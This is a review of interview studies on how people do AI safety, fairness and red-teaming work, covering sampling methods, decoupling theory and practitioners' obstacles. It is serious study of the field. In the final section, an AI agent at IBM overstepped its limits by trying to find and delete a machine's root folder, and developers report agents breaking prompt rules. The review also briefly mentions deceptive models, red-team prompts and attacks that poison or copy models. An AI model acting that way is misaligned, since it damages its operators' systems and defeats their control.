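# What interview and fieldwork studies show about how AI safety work is done

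## How researchers study the people who do AI safety work

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) employ people to check that their systems are safe, fair and lawful, and people in consultancies, universities and public bodies do similar checking from outside. Since 2019 researchers, most of them academics, have interviewed these people, sent them questionnaires and occasionally watched them at work, to learn what the checking involves and what hinders it. Their methods come largely from sociology and from human-computer interaction, the branch of computer science that studies how people make and use computer systems. The people they study are practitioners, meaning people whose jobs include building, testing, auditing or governing AI systems.

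### Who the practitioners are

Many practitioners work in "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability in AI products. For *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2022) read 79 job advertisements in this field from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. They sorted the jobs into seven occupations. Technical researchers develop new methods, while other researchers study company policy and assess the likely impact of products. Engineers write tools that watch for bias, and data scientists test models against measures of fairness. Managers bring these practices into product development, directors set the strategy for the whole company, and policy analysts interpret laws and deal with lawmakers.

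Because Rismani and Moon searched for titles such as "AI ethics lead", their list probably misses machine learning engineers who build and train a product and have safety as one duty among many. Red teamers deliberately try to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. Ren, Cheon and Li (*Organization Matters*, 2025) interviewed 17 people in China about red teaming, including company employees, outside contractors, engineers who did it on top of their ordinary work, a product manager and several university researchers. Auditors, who may work inside or outside the company, assess an AI system or its developer against a standard. Smaller companies that cannot afford their own specialists sometimes hire auditors. The last group is researchers at frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable general-purpose models.

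Someone in that last group who tests whether a model would deceive its operators will probably say she works in AI safety, while someone at a bank who tests whether a credit model treats women worse than men will more likely say responsible AI, or AI ethics, the academic field behind much of that work. The two communities developed separately. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) dates the formation of both to the mid-2010s. AI safety started from the problem of alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend, and drew on the writings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky about machines that might threaten human survival. AI ethics grew as systems already in use began to do visible harm, and it became established at two conferences, one on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT) and the other on AI, ethics and society (AIES).

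Some AI ethics researchers complain that worry about remote catastrophes draws money and talent away from people whom AI harms now. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Some safety researchers complain in turn that a call for justice or inclusivity gives an engineer little to change in a model. Roytburg and Miller also mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of ties stayed within one community. That figure probably misses some exchange between the two groups, because it leaves out preprints, where much safety research first appears, and because people can read each other's work without writing together.

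A study of the papers' contents supports the same conclusion, however. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify about 3,500 papers and checked part of its work by hand. They found that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Yet the two fields share many problems. Researchers in both try to explain the decisions of opaque models, worry about misleading benchmarks (standard tests that developers use to compare models), and study misuse and weak regulation.

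The vocabulary is unsettled too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use "responsible AI" as an umbrella term for both fields. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against reserving "AI safety" for future catastrophes, partly because developers could then talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. In interview studies, where researchers recruit therefore determines which community they meet. Rismani and Moon recruited partly from people who had published at FAccT and AIES, while Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a newer conference that draws people from both sides. Findings about practitioners in one sample may not apply to those in the other.

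### How an interview study is made

Interviews are the usual method. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practice in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* and found that 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Most such interviews are semi-structured, meaning the interviewer follows a list of topics but may pursue whatever the person says. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe their procedure from start to finish in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. They wanted to know how people create and choose the collections of hostile prompts that red teamers use to test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots.

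Researchers can't draw a random sample of red teamers because no list of all of them exists. Such lists do exist for some populations. For *Decoupling revisited*, a study of charities around San Francisco, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) picked 264 charities at random from 7,106 in tax records and interviewed the leaders of 200. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues instead used purposive sampling, which means they chose people for their relevant experience. They searched two public websites where researchers share data and code, removed duplicates and work on other subjects, and found 107 candidates. They ranked the candidates by how often others had downloaded, endorsed or cited their work. Starting from the top, they invited 76, drawing evenly on people who had built their own datasets and people who had reused someone else's.

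Twenty-two people accepted the invitation to take part, twelve of them dataset creators and ten reusers. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry accepted, about one in five, compared with about one in three of everyone else. Fifteen of the 22 participants were doctoral students. The study is therefore mainly about academics whose datasets are public and popular, and its findings may not apply to red teaming inside companies.

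Snowball sampling, in which participants put researchers in touch with other participants, can reach people whom no website lists. Ren and colleagues first recruited through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked those participants to help recruit others from their networks. A familiar drawback of this method is that people tend to know people like themselves.

Researchers then prepare an interview guide, a list of topics and questions. Ren and colleagues tried theirs out on two participants, then reworded and reordered it. It began with easy questions, such as how long the person had used generative AI, then moved on to a typical working day and methods of testing. The question of how the employer protected staff who had to look at harmful material came late in the interview. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues adapted their questions to each person. Before an interview, they read the participant's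 papers and the public description of the dataset so that they could ask about specific decisions in that work. They did this to reduce idealised recall, in which people describe a textbook version of their methods instead of what they actually did.

An ethics board normally approves the research plan beforehand, and participants consent to being recorded. Anonymity takes more than leaving out names, because in a small field a job title and a city may be enough to identify someone. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) identifies its interviewees by letter codes and describes their employers, job titles, technologies and locations only in general terms. Rismani and Moon collected no demographic information. Ren and colleagues print each participant's age, gender, role and team size, which helps readers judge the sample but also makes participants easier for colleagues to identify. Hiding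 details has a drawback too, since readers who don't know the participants' employers can't tell whether five complaints come from five companies or from one.

The researchers then transcribe the recordings and correct the transcripts against the audio, as Rismani did by hand. Next they code the text by attaching short labels to passages. In the study of red teaming datasets, the two interviewers each labelled the first few transcripts alone. They then compared their labels, argued over the differences and merged the labels into one codebook, which they applied to the remaining transcripts, returning to the earlier ones where necessary. They ended with 47 sub-codes under 21 codes, in three themes. For example, a passage about where a participant's first prompts came from would get the sub-code "sources", under the code "seed data", within the theme of developing datasets. Ren and colleagues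 reduced 266 codes to 31 categories and then to a few themes. Themes are therefore more abstract than what participants said, and another team might well have grouped the same material differently.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues stopped recruiting when they reached saturation, the point at which further interviews stop producing new themes. Saturation suggests that the researchers have heard most of what this kind of participant has to say on these topics, but it does not show how common something is in the whole population. If 15 of 22 interviewees describe a problem, it does not follow that two thirds of all red teamers have it. Saturation also does not establish whether interviewees' accounts are accurate, a question on which methodologists disagree.

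Other methods have different strengths and weaknesses. In ethnography, a researcher spends a long time with the people being studied and records what they do, including habits they would never think to mention. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues decided against observation, partly because companies keep red teaming confidential and academic teams do the same until they publish, and partly because watching someone choose a prompt does not reveal why she chose it. A survey asks many people the same fixed questions, so researchers can count answers and compare groups, but they cannot follow up on a surprising reply. Bo and colleagues combined a survey with interviews. In the survey, 93 researchers rated how useful they found various methods and what kept them from using them, and 17 then explained their views in interviews. In a workshop, a dozen or so practitioners might try out a new checklist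 together. The researchers can watch them reason and disagree, but only over a task the researchers have set.

### What a "gap" can mean

Many of these studies describe a gap between principle and practice, but "gap" can mean several different things. Suppose a company is about to launch a tool that ranks job applicants. Its published policy requires a fairness review before every launch. A reviewer must compare how often the tool rejects qualified men and qualified women, then do the same for different ethnic groups. Engineers must fix any large difference before the launch.

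Stated practice is what an organisation says it does in its policies and publications. Reported practice is what practitioners say they and their colleagues do, as when a product manager describes a review to an interviewer. Observed practice is what somebody did, as shown by a researcher who was in the room, a dated test log or a measurement of the tool.

Suppose the manager tells the interviewer that the team compared men with women but skipped ethnicity because it had no data. Her report differs from the policy, and an interviewer who has read the policy can discover this in an afternoon. Suppose she also says, with apparent sincerity, that the review came before the decision to launch, but the log dates the test two days after the decision. Her report then differs from observation. No number of interviews with her would reveal this, and a researcher could not tell from the log alone whether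 she lied, misremembered or repeated what a colleague had told her.

Or suppose the reviewer carried out every step on time and found no large difference. After the launch, qualified women still get fewer job interviews than equally qualified men, because recruiters read only the first ten names and the review didn't cover the order of names near the top. In this version, practice differs from outcome. The manager's account is true and the log is complete, so nobody can see that the review failed without finding out what happened to the applicants.

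Safety science, the study of accidents and safe working in industries such as aviation, has a similar vocabulary. In his talk *Whose Work is it Anyway?*, the psychologist Steven Shorrock (2019) distinguishes work as people imagine it, prescribe it, disclose it and do it. Stated practice corresponds roughly to work-as-prescribed, and reported practice to work-as-disclosed. According to Shorrock (2020), in *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed*, what people disclose tends to differ from what they do because they lack knowledge of the work, find its technical details hard to convey or fear the consequences of speaking. Observed practice comes closer to work-as-done but can still differ from it, for example when someone ticks off a test in a log that nobody ran.

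### Why practice departs from policy

Organisational sociologists have a general explanation for such gaps, which they call decoupling. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal procedures partly to look legitimate to outsiders, and then shield their daily work from those procedures. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two forms. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out, because it lacks the will or the capacity. The missing comparison of ethnic groups is an example. In means–ends decoupling, people carry out the policy but it contributes little to its purpose, as with the review that happened on schedule but overlooked the top of the ranking.

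Financial and quality audits are a standard example of the means–ends form. Bromley and colleagues take this example from the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described organisations that set up audit committees and appoint audit officers. These organisations carry out the audits, so policy and practice agree, but the audits are kept separate from their main work and only loosely connected to it.

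Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling has become the more common and more consequential form of decoupling, now that organisations are under pressure to bring their practices into line with their policies. Where it is hard to tell whether an activity achieves its aim, they expect organisations to develop more complicated internal structures, reform themselves continually, and divert resources from their core goals. Ren and colleagues apply both forms of decoupling to red teaming. A red-teaming exercise can become a formality that takes effort without uncovering real risks, and a company worried about its reputation can adopt a safety policy without putting it into practice. A mismatch between what people report and what researchers observe concerns the accuracy of an account. An inaccurate account can hide either form of decoupling, but it is not itself decoupling.

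Safety scientists distinguish work-as-imagined, which is people's assumptions about how they or others should work, from work-as-done. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, traces this contrast to French ergonomics of the 1950s. The difference causes trouble when the people who write the procedures are far from the work and rely on late or partly obsolete information about it. Hollnagel argues that nobody can prescribe work exactly, because nobody can know in advance the conditions in which others will have to do it. He therefore treats the difference as a source of information about the work as well as a possible problem, whereas older schools of management assumed the procedure was right and treated departures from it as inefficiency. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams likewise define the two terms without assuming that either the procedure or the practice is right.

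The two traditions can explain the skipped comparison in the invented review very differently. A sociologist of decoupling would ask whether the company ever meant the policy seriously. Hollnagel would ask what the policy's author had imagined, and might learn that she assumed the company held data on applicants' ethnicity, when its lawyers had forbidden anyone to collect it. These explanations are compatible, since Bromley and Powell's first form of decoupling covers lack of capacity as well as lack of will. But they call for different remedies, because better data will not help if the managers never cared, and a stricter policy cannot make up for missing data. An interviewer who asks only whether the team followed the procedure will get the same answer in both cases, so a good interview guide also includes a question about what stood in the way.

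## Interviews with fairness and responsible AI staff

By 2018 academics had published many statistical definitions of fairness and software for testing models against them, mostly without consulting the people who would have to use them. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten large companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners to see how widely the same themes applied. The teams' products ranged from chatbots and web search to automated essay scoring. Most interviewees recalled times when their team had found a product treating some people unfairly. They then imagined reliving one of those times with an oracle that could answer any question, so that they could describe what they needed without first wondering whether it existed.

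Most interviewees worked on teams that lacked basic things they needed, including a routine for collecting balanced data and a measure of fairness to track. Teams looked for security flaws before anyone complained, but they often learned of serious fairness problems from customers' complaints or the press. In the survey, 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said it gave fairness none.

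Holstein and colleagues found some of their interviewees by searching the news for products that reporters had called biased and writing to the teams responsible. Many people they contacted refused because they feared being identified in the press or revealing trade secrets. The researchers acknowledge that those who agreed were probably more interested in fairness than most, so the interviews are best read as an account of what obstructs people who are already trying to make their products fairer.

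*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on fieldwork and on interviews with 17 "ethics owners", staff for whom ethics was the job or at least a personal mission, at companies with more than 1,000 employees and offices in California. The researchers argue that ethics owners have to work within three assumptions of the technology industry: that its talented people can be trusted to use their own judgment, that social problems have technical solutions, and that the market will reward the best of these solutions. A code of ethics fits the first assumption because it leaves the decision to the engineer, and a software package that measures bias fits the second. A company can adopt either without doing much to question the business that caused the problem.

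For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues held 14 interviews and 27 workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a fairness checklist. They found that fairness work in these companies depended on a few enthusiasts and followed no fixed procedure. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people, 21 of them based in the United States, from 19 organisations in late 2019. Interviewees most often said that their organisation acted only when reporters or regulators pushed it. A few described organisations that had begun to review their systems before anything went wrong.

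For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, mostly with current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or the advice of company lawyers. The staff they interviewed said their companies had hired them to make products more ethical but had given them little authority to do so, so they had to rely on persuasion.

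These studies agree on a good deal, but they are not fully independent. Four of the five research teams report using snowball sampling, so some of their interviewees may have been colleagues, and readers cannot check because all five teams hide company names. Employees of Microsoft, Google, Spotify and Accenture co-wrote some of the studies. This probably helped them win interviewees' trust, but it also means that some of them were studying the industry that employed them.

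### How a commitment weakens inside a company

Interviewees describe five things that can weaken a company's public promise to build fair AI before the promise reaches a product. None of the researchers followed a single promise from start to finish, so the sequence combines accounts from different companies, and any one company may have only some of these problems.

Responsible AI work often begins with employees who were not hired to do it. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 did this work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had looked into possible bias in models being prepared for release. Holstein and colleagues also found people who worked on fairness in their own time. Participants told Madaio and colleagues that people learned of problems when an engineer happened to notice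 one and mentioned it to whoever sat nearby.

Work that staff volunteer to do is easily dropped. One product manager told Madaio and colleagues that when a team is short of time, it first drops tasks outside the official process, however good everyone's intentions. Three separate samples support this point, but it may be the most dated part of the account, since Deng and colleagues find more specialised jobs and formal procedures in studies published from 2023 on.

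Even when someone is responsible for the work, they have to fit it around launch dates that others set. According to Ali and colleagues, product managers control the time and money, and senior leaders set the dates, partly to beat investors' expectations. Product teams often consult responsible AI staff late, for instance after training a model and just before releasing it. Fixing a serious problem then requires rushed work or a delay, if the team can still fix it at all. This is one way a review could end up dated two days after the decision to launch, as in the example of the invented hiring tool. Interviewees had better experiences when teams consulted them while still deciding what to build.

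Few product staff seem to have been hostile. One former employee of a large company recalled colleagues who liked her suggestions but had to get the product out. An engineer told Madaio and colleagues that competitors were releasing something every week and that a company that spent three years on a product would fail. Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners for a doctoral dissertation, *Beyond the Algorithm*, and also heard of organisations that put speed before ethical reflection and enforced their ethical standards weakly. The problem has evidently persisted, though nine interviews are too few to show how common it still is.

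Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director outside responsible AI, whom they call Siva. He had never consulted his company's fairness team and saw no need to, because each team had its own standards and reviewed its own launches. He said he had never noticed a fairness problem close to a launch or after one, though academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Siva described the company as well managed and said such issues rarely came up, but responsible AI staff would probably have seen him as an obstacle.

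Companies also want numbers. Staff at the companies Ali and colleagues studied described "North Star" metrics, headline figures such as revenue or monthly users that guide a company's decisions and determine people's promotions. A doctoral student who had interned at one company said his team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. He saw no evidence that strong while he was there, and without it the company carried on by default. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said no available metric captured the effect of their work. Some had to translate that effect into clicks or new users, and some thought a misleading metric was worse than none.

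Yet many of the same people wanted a metric for their own work. At the meetings of ethics owners that Metcalf and colleagues attended, discussion nearly always turned to including some measure of ethics in annual staff reviews. A trust and safety employee told Ali and colleagues that a single North Star metric on fairness would have changed everything. But people first have to agree on what to measure. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on interviews with 26 practitioners in 23 countries, ends by calling for agreed definitions of fairness that suit the context, with matching metrics. Meanwhile, staff spend time trying to measure something that may not be measurable when they could be improving products, which is the diversion of resources that Bromley and Powell expected.

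Without authority or convincing numbers, responsible AI staff rely on personal relationships. One told Ali and colleagues that before presenting results, he would find out who on the product team had the most influence so that he could get that person to attend. Another said it was delicate to ask engineers for help often enough to get it without annoying them. Designers and programme managers can also act as go-betweens. Deng and colleagues draw on several interview and workshop studies, including one of Deng's own on work across teams, to show how such staff help engineers and others collaborate on tasks like making a model's workings clearer.

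A reorganisation can undo this. Several interviewees complained to Ali and colleagues about how often their companies rearranged teams, and the intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what his predecessors had tried. The evidence is thinner than for the earlier steps, because only one study supports the claim in any detail, its fullest account comes from one intern, and the researchers infer that reorganisations broke alliances rather than documenting a case. Still, the inference is reasonable, because Rakova and colleagues also found that people depended on personal ties to get anything done, and a transfer is more likely to disrupt those ties than a written rule.

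Finally, the person who raises a concern takes a risk. One participant told Madaio and colleagues that with no set time for speaking up, the only way to do it was to be an "annoying squeaky wheel". Others feared that speaking up would hurt their careers. A designer remembered senior staff, who had less to lose, urging a room full of juniors to do the ethical thing and not worry about the consequences. One man interviewed by Ali and colleagues had started the AI ethics work at his company but left because he expected to be the one who would find a problem just before a launch, and saw nothing to protect him if he did. Many interviewees thought the pressure fell hardest on colleagues from marginalised groups, and cited the departure from Google of Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist.

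Interviews are good evidence that staff fear retaliation, but much weaker evidence that it happens. Ali and colleagues did not compare the careers of people who spoke up with those of people who kept quiet. Still, fear can silence people even when it is unjustified. In *It's about power* (2023), Widder and colleagues studied software engineers' ethical concerns and what the engineers felt they could do about them. *Power and Play* (2024), also by Widder and colleagues, examines the "license to critique", a freedom to object that some team members have and others lack.

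Some of the staff Ali and colleagues interviewed did get products changed, so the paper rejects the simple charge of ethics washing, in which a company merely pretends to care. It found that the same concern could succeed or fail depending on who heard it. One interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. That tactic is limited because some harms don't make a product worse for the people who pay for it. Several interviewees also recalled cases in which the right answer was to leave AI out of a feature, which is hard to present as an improvement to the AI. When Rakova and colleagues discussed their early findings at a workshop, several groups independently asked for the power to veto a system regardless of any other consideration.

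### Why checklists and toolkits do not fit

To depend less on brave individuals, a company can give every team a checklist or a software toolkit. Many existing checklists and toolkits fail because their designers misunderstood the work that teams do.

The first difficulty is that most methods for testing fairness require each person's gender or ethnicity, which many teams don't have. Companies that make products for American schools, for example, usually can't collect this information because privacy law or the school district forbids it. One automated-hiring team interviewed by Holstein and colleagues tried to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but gave up on the tool because it was unreliable. Other interviewees worried that such tools would introduce biases of their own and would also need auditing.

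Research papers also tended to treat the training data as fixed and adjust the model, whereas most of the people Holstein and colleagues interviewed started with the data. An engineer who worked on essay scoring needed examples of African American students with high scores, which were rare in the data. The engineer wanted help deciding which schools to collect essays from, which a tool for correcting a finished model doesn't provide. Sometimes a team knew what data it lacked but couldn't get it. One image captioning system kept misidentifying celebrities from certain countries, and the developer couldn't choose more pictures of Taiwanese stars because nobody on the team knew what they looked like.

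Fairness work also depends on the product. Standard fairness measures suit systems that allocate things such as jobs or loans, because an analyst can compare how often each group receives them. A search engine or chatbot can do harm by repeating a demeaning stereotype, and whether it has done so may depend on what the user typed. The groups to compare also vary by product. A director who worked on general-purpose tools pointed out that for software that grades writing, the relevant groups may be native and non-native speakers. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021) studied how teams design disaggregated evaluations, which measure a system's performance separately for each demographic group. It started from earlier findings that teams use such methods differently than their designers intended, partly because of the organisations the teams work in. Resources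 meant for every product can end up too general for any of them, a problem that *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues) calls decontextualization.

A checklist can also come at the wrong stage of the work. Many checklists in circulation by 2020 were organized by principle, while product teams think in stages, from first idea to release and after. Participants in workshops run by Madaio and colleagues wanted each item to come up at a point where their team already paused, and the researchers organized their checklist around six stages. Some items were still awkward because teams tracked revenue and speed after release but not fairness, and most participants doubted that they had the means to consult the people a system would affect.

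In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) studied the difficulty of involving the public through 12 interviews, nine of them with practitioners at commercial AI developers. Public involvement was expensive, happened in scattered projects, and gave the people who took part no power over decisions. A team could therefore truthfully tick a checklist item about consulting outsiders without letting them change anything.

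Madaio and colleagues describe similar problems with checklists in aviation. Aircraft manufacturers wrote many of the checklists that pilots used, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own routines. Pilots skipped items they thought redundant or ran several together, and a series of crashes in the 1980s prompted researchers to find out why. They concluded that the checklist itself was only the most visible part of the problem and that much depended on the airline using it.

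Even a checklist that fits can become a formality. Workshop participants remembered colleagues who had ticked off every item on a security checklist and wrongly believed that they were safe. Metcalf and colleagues call this "the illusion of completion". To avoid it, Madaio and colleagues left out numerical thresholds, which teams might learn to game, and wrote items that prompt a team to define and scrutinise its own criteria. But engineers who received fairness toolkits at the companies Ali and colleagues studied wanted a threshold, and asked whether the target was 80% or 85%. People who have been told to hit a number will be frustrated by a checklist without one, though including a number may end the discussion too soon.

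Participants nevertheless saw one clear benefit in a checklist. They expected that people could ask about fairness without looking like troublemakers if an official process required it. This benefit is untested, because the participants judged the checklist in workshops and did not use it on a product.

### Whether "gap" is the right word

*Beyond the principle-practice gap*, by Thao Do-Ngoc and Emma Carmel, argues that people work out what privacy or fairness requires when they deal with particular data and users, and revise their view as they go. The paper therefore disputes the picture presented so far, in which practice falls short of principles that are already settled when a project starts. Ruster and Davis make the same point in their 2025 paper, *The Gaps that Never Were*.

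They add that many ethical decisions look like technical ones. An engineer who chooses which records represent "risk" partly decides who comes under suspicion, yet ethics reviewers often see only the resulting system. They also object that most earlier studies dealt with technology companies, where the profit motive can readily explain any shortfall. To find out what happens when people share a cause, Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who develop, study or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking, including developers, researchers, law enforcement officers and people from charities and businesses. The interviews took place between October 2025 and February 2026.

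Two interviewees, whom the paper calls N and E, illustrate the objection. N's organisation runs a chatbot for people who may be suffering exploitation. N assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no accounts, doesn't collect IP addresses, resets after two idle hours and has a quick-exit button. E, who gathers intelligence on the dark web, took privacy to mean looking after data already held, and thought it should give way when people were being exploited. Someone who checked both against a written privacy principle might report that N complied and E fell short. Do-Ngoc and Carmel would say that this misses the interviewees' reasoning, since both wanted to protect victims but disagreed about what that required.

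They describe four moments rather than a single gap. Someone has to notice a concern, judge it important, be able to act on it, and get the result built into the system in a lasting form. One team went through all four when it considered whether a screening tool for workers should collect photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff were in favour, but the developers decided that the photographs would put workers at too much risk and left them out. An auditor who examined the finished tool would find no trace of this decision, because the tool just doesn't collect photographs.

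The interviews support the claim that committed people can attach different meanings to the same principle and connect those meanings with specific features of their systems. They are weaker evidence about causes, because fourteen people in very different jobs are too few to show whether profession, employer or temperament explains the difference between N and E. One interviewee, K, built tools for police and border agencies but opposed using linked data to identify individuals, so work setting evidently doesn't determine a person's view. Do-Ngoc and Carmel acknowledge that they relied on people's accounts and did not watch anyone develop or use a system. They also interviewed no survivors or affected workers, who might have judged both designs differently.

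The researchers' evidence about what people fail to notice is especially hard to interpret. They asked an investigator, A, whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, and A apologised for having little to add. They suggest that A's work had left A without a way to frame the concern. That may be right, but A might also have seen the danger and not wanted to discuss it on a recording.

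The objection damages the earlier studies more where the company's commitment was vague. If a policy requires only that products be fair, nobody can tell whether a team has carried it out until someone decides what fairness means for that product. Holstein and colleagues had already found teams struggling to decide even which groups to compare. But if the policy requires a reviewer to compare rejection rates for men and women before every launch, and the reviewer doesn't, "gap" is an accurate word for what happened.

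Several of the anti-trafficking cases look like ordinary gaps of this kind. One interviewee, who worked on software for monitoring supply chains, said that revenue had to come first. Another believed that a tool for detecting forced labour needed long engagement with its users, but had no money or mandate for that work and became discouraged. Both accounts resemble those in Ali and colleagues' interviews. Do-Ngoc and Carmel list the points at which concerns get lost and propose a different remedy for each, so their argument counts more against the idea of a single gap with one cause than against the idea that practice can fall short.

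The usual interview guide is unlikely to uncover harms that nobody on the team thought of. When researchers ask what stood in the way, interviewees will describe launch dates, missing metrics and nervous colleagues, because those are obstacles to something they were already trying to do. To find the harms the team never considered, researchers would have to ask how it chose its data and categories, or talk to the people on whom the system was used.

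## Interviews with engineers who build AI products

Most people who build AI products are software engineers, data scientists and designers rather than responsible AI staff. Their job is to make a product work, and safety is one of their many duties. Researchers who interview them mostly ask about data, tests and repairs. The answers matter because these workers usually have to fix whatever a fairness specialist or an auditor finds.

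### Neglected data and missing defences

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 practitioners between May and July 2020. Twenty-three worked in or on India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West African countries. All applied AI where mistakes can hurt someone, for example in cancer detection, lending or landslide detection. The title comes from an interviewee in Indian healthcare. New models brought publications and job offers, while employers and clients seldom rewarded careful work on data.

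The researchers call the result "data cascades", in which a problem with data sets off further problems that do damage later. For instance, developers trained eye disease detectors on clean images, and the detectors failed in clinics when small specks of dust appeared on the pictures. 92% of the interviewees described at least one cascade, and 45.3% described two or more.

The most common kind of data problem, described by 54.7% of interviewees, began when a system was used in the physical world, where weather might move a traffic camera, for example. Interviewees also described developers making decisions about subjects they did not know well (43.4%). One team in India predicted where poachers would strike, then learned from the patrollers that its data left out most past attacks. Conflicting rewards caused trouble for 32.1%. A community health worker lost interest in collecting good data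 because the pay was 3,000 rupees a month regardless of the data's quality. Poor documentation affected 20.8%, including a robotics team that lost four months of medical data.

The paper calls the 92% figure a prevalence, but it applies only to a purposive and snowball sample. The definition of a cascade is also broad, covering damage from wasted time to harm to patients. The finding about timing is more useful. Some cascades took two or three years to appear, almost always after release. Teams had been monitoring the accuracy of the whole system, but that measure cannot identify the faulty data.

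*Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) cites interviews by Qian and colleagues with ten dataset practitioners at one organisation. The practitioners treated data quality as a priority but had no shared definition of it, and often just looked through the data to see whether anything seemed wrong.

Security was another neglected duty. An attacker can corrupt a model's training data, copy the model, or alter an input slightly so that the model misreads it. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, asked 28 organisations how they defended against such attacks. At each one they interviewed the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security, who in small organisations could be the same person. All 28 said the security of their AI mattered to the business, but only five had a working knowledge of these attacks and only six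 were ready to assign staff to the problem. About nine in ten said they lacked the right tools. (The paper gives 25 of 28 in one place and 22 of 25 in another.)

One security analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" and was far more worried about fraudulent emails and ordinary malware. Many analysts assumed that popular free toolkits from companies like Google and Facebook were already secure, and some customers of cloud services expected the provider to handle security. The sample leaned towards fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, which one would expect to be better prepared than average, so less careful industries were probably no better defended.

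Lack of knowledge only partly explains why AI products lack defences against attacks on their models. In the 15 interviews for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), 13 people mentioned ordinary defences such as passwords and encryption. Eight also mentioned a measure that protects against attacks on models, but they often saw it as a normal part of building the system and did not connect it with security. One interviewee described criminals who exploited gaps in an AI system for semi-automated fraud, probably without knowing that the technique had a name. In a 2023 paper whose title begins "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy", Mink, Kaur and colleagues studied the root causes of missing defences. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a study of 72 participants by Boenisch and colleagues, which traced low awareness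 of these threats to teams' habit of putting functionality first.

### How developers of AI agents rank and control risks

An AI agent uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions with tools such as databases and web services. Unlike a chatbot that gives a bad answer, an agent that goes wrong can damage the computer it runs on. One developer at IBM recalled that the company's cybersecurity team had flagged an agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a machine.

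That developer was one of 35 whom Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *The Perils of Agency*. All 35 worked at IBM, on different product teams. Before the interview, each developer chose the three principles of most concern for their product from a list that included privacy, fairness and accountability, then marked which related risks applied. The researchers drew five of those risks at random and asked the developer to rank them and explain the order.

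Developers worried most about whether the agent would work. Nineteen of the 35 were concerned about inaccuracy, which is worse in an agent because an early error can spoil every later step. Sixteen mentioned actions that nobody could explain or trace, and 14 mentioned leaks of confidential or personal information. Eight feared that an agent would break its rules, which developers usually write as prompt instructions that the model may not follow.

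Fourteen developers said they ranked a risk higher if it threatened the quality of the agent's work. Developers also considered whether users would adopt the product (13 developers), how bad a failure in live use would be (12), the legal consequences (11) and the company's business goals (nine). Some also ranked a risk higher because nobody yet knew how to reduce it. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers think about risk in terms of business success and pay less attention to wider harms such as job losses and lost privacy.

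That conclusion is plausible, but the ranking exercise is weak evidence for it. A developer could rank job losses only after choosing the principle that covered them and marking them as relevant, and only if the random draw then included them. One developer of a healthcare agent was able to rank its effect on human agency, and put it first. The point about privacy also needs qualifying, because the 14 developers who worried about leaks were partly worried about customers' personal data. They seldom mentioned how much data an agent needs about its users even when nothing leaks.

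The developers also explained why known risks go unaddressed. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering work that safeguards require, 12 said safeguards made the agent perform worse, and nine cited time pressure, which responsible AI staff also commonly complain about. Fifteen said they had limited responsibility for a risk because another team had built the component or because the risk fell outside their job. One said "I'm the tech guy" and thought the organisation was responsible when an agent's behaviour could not be reproduced.

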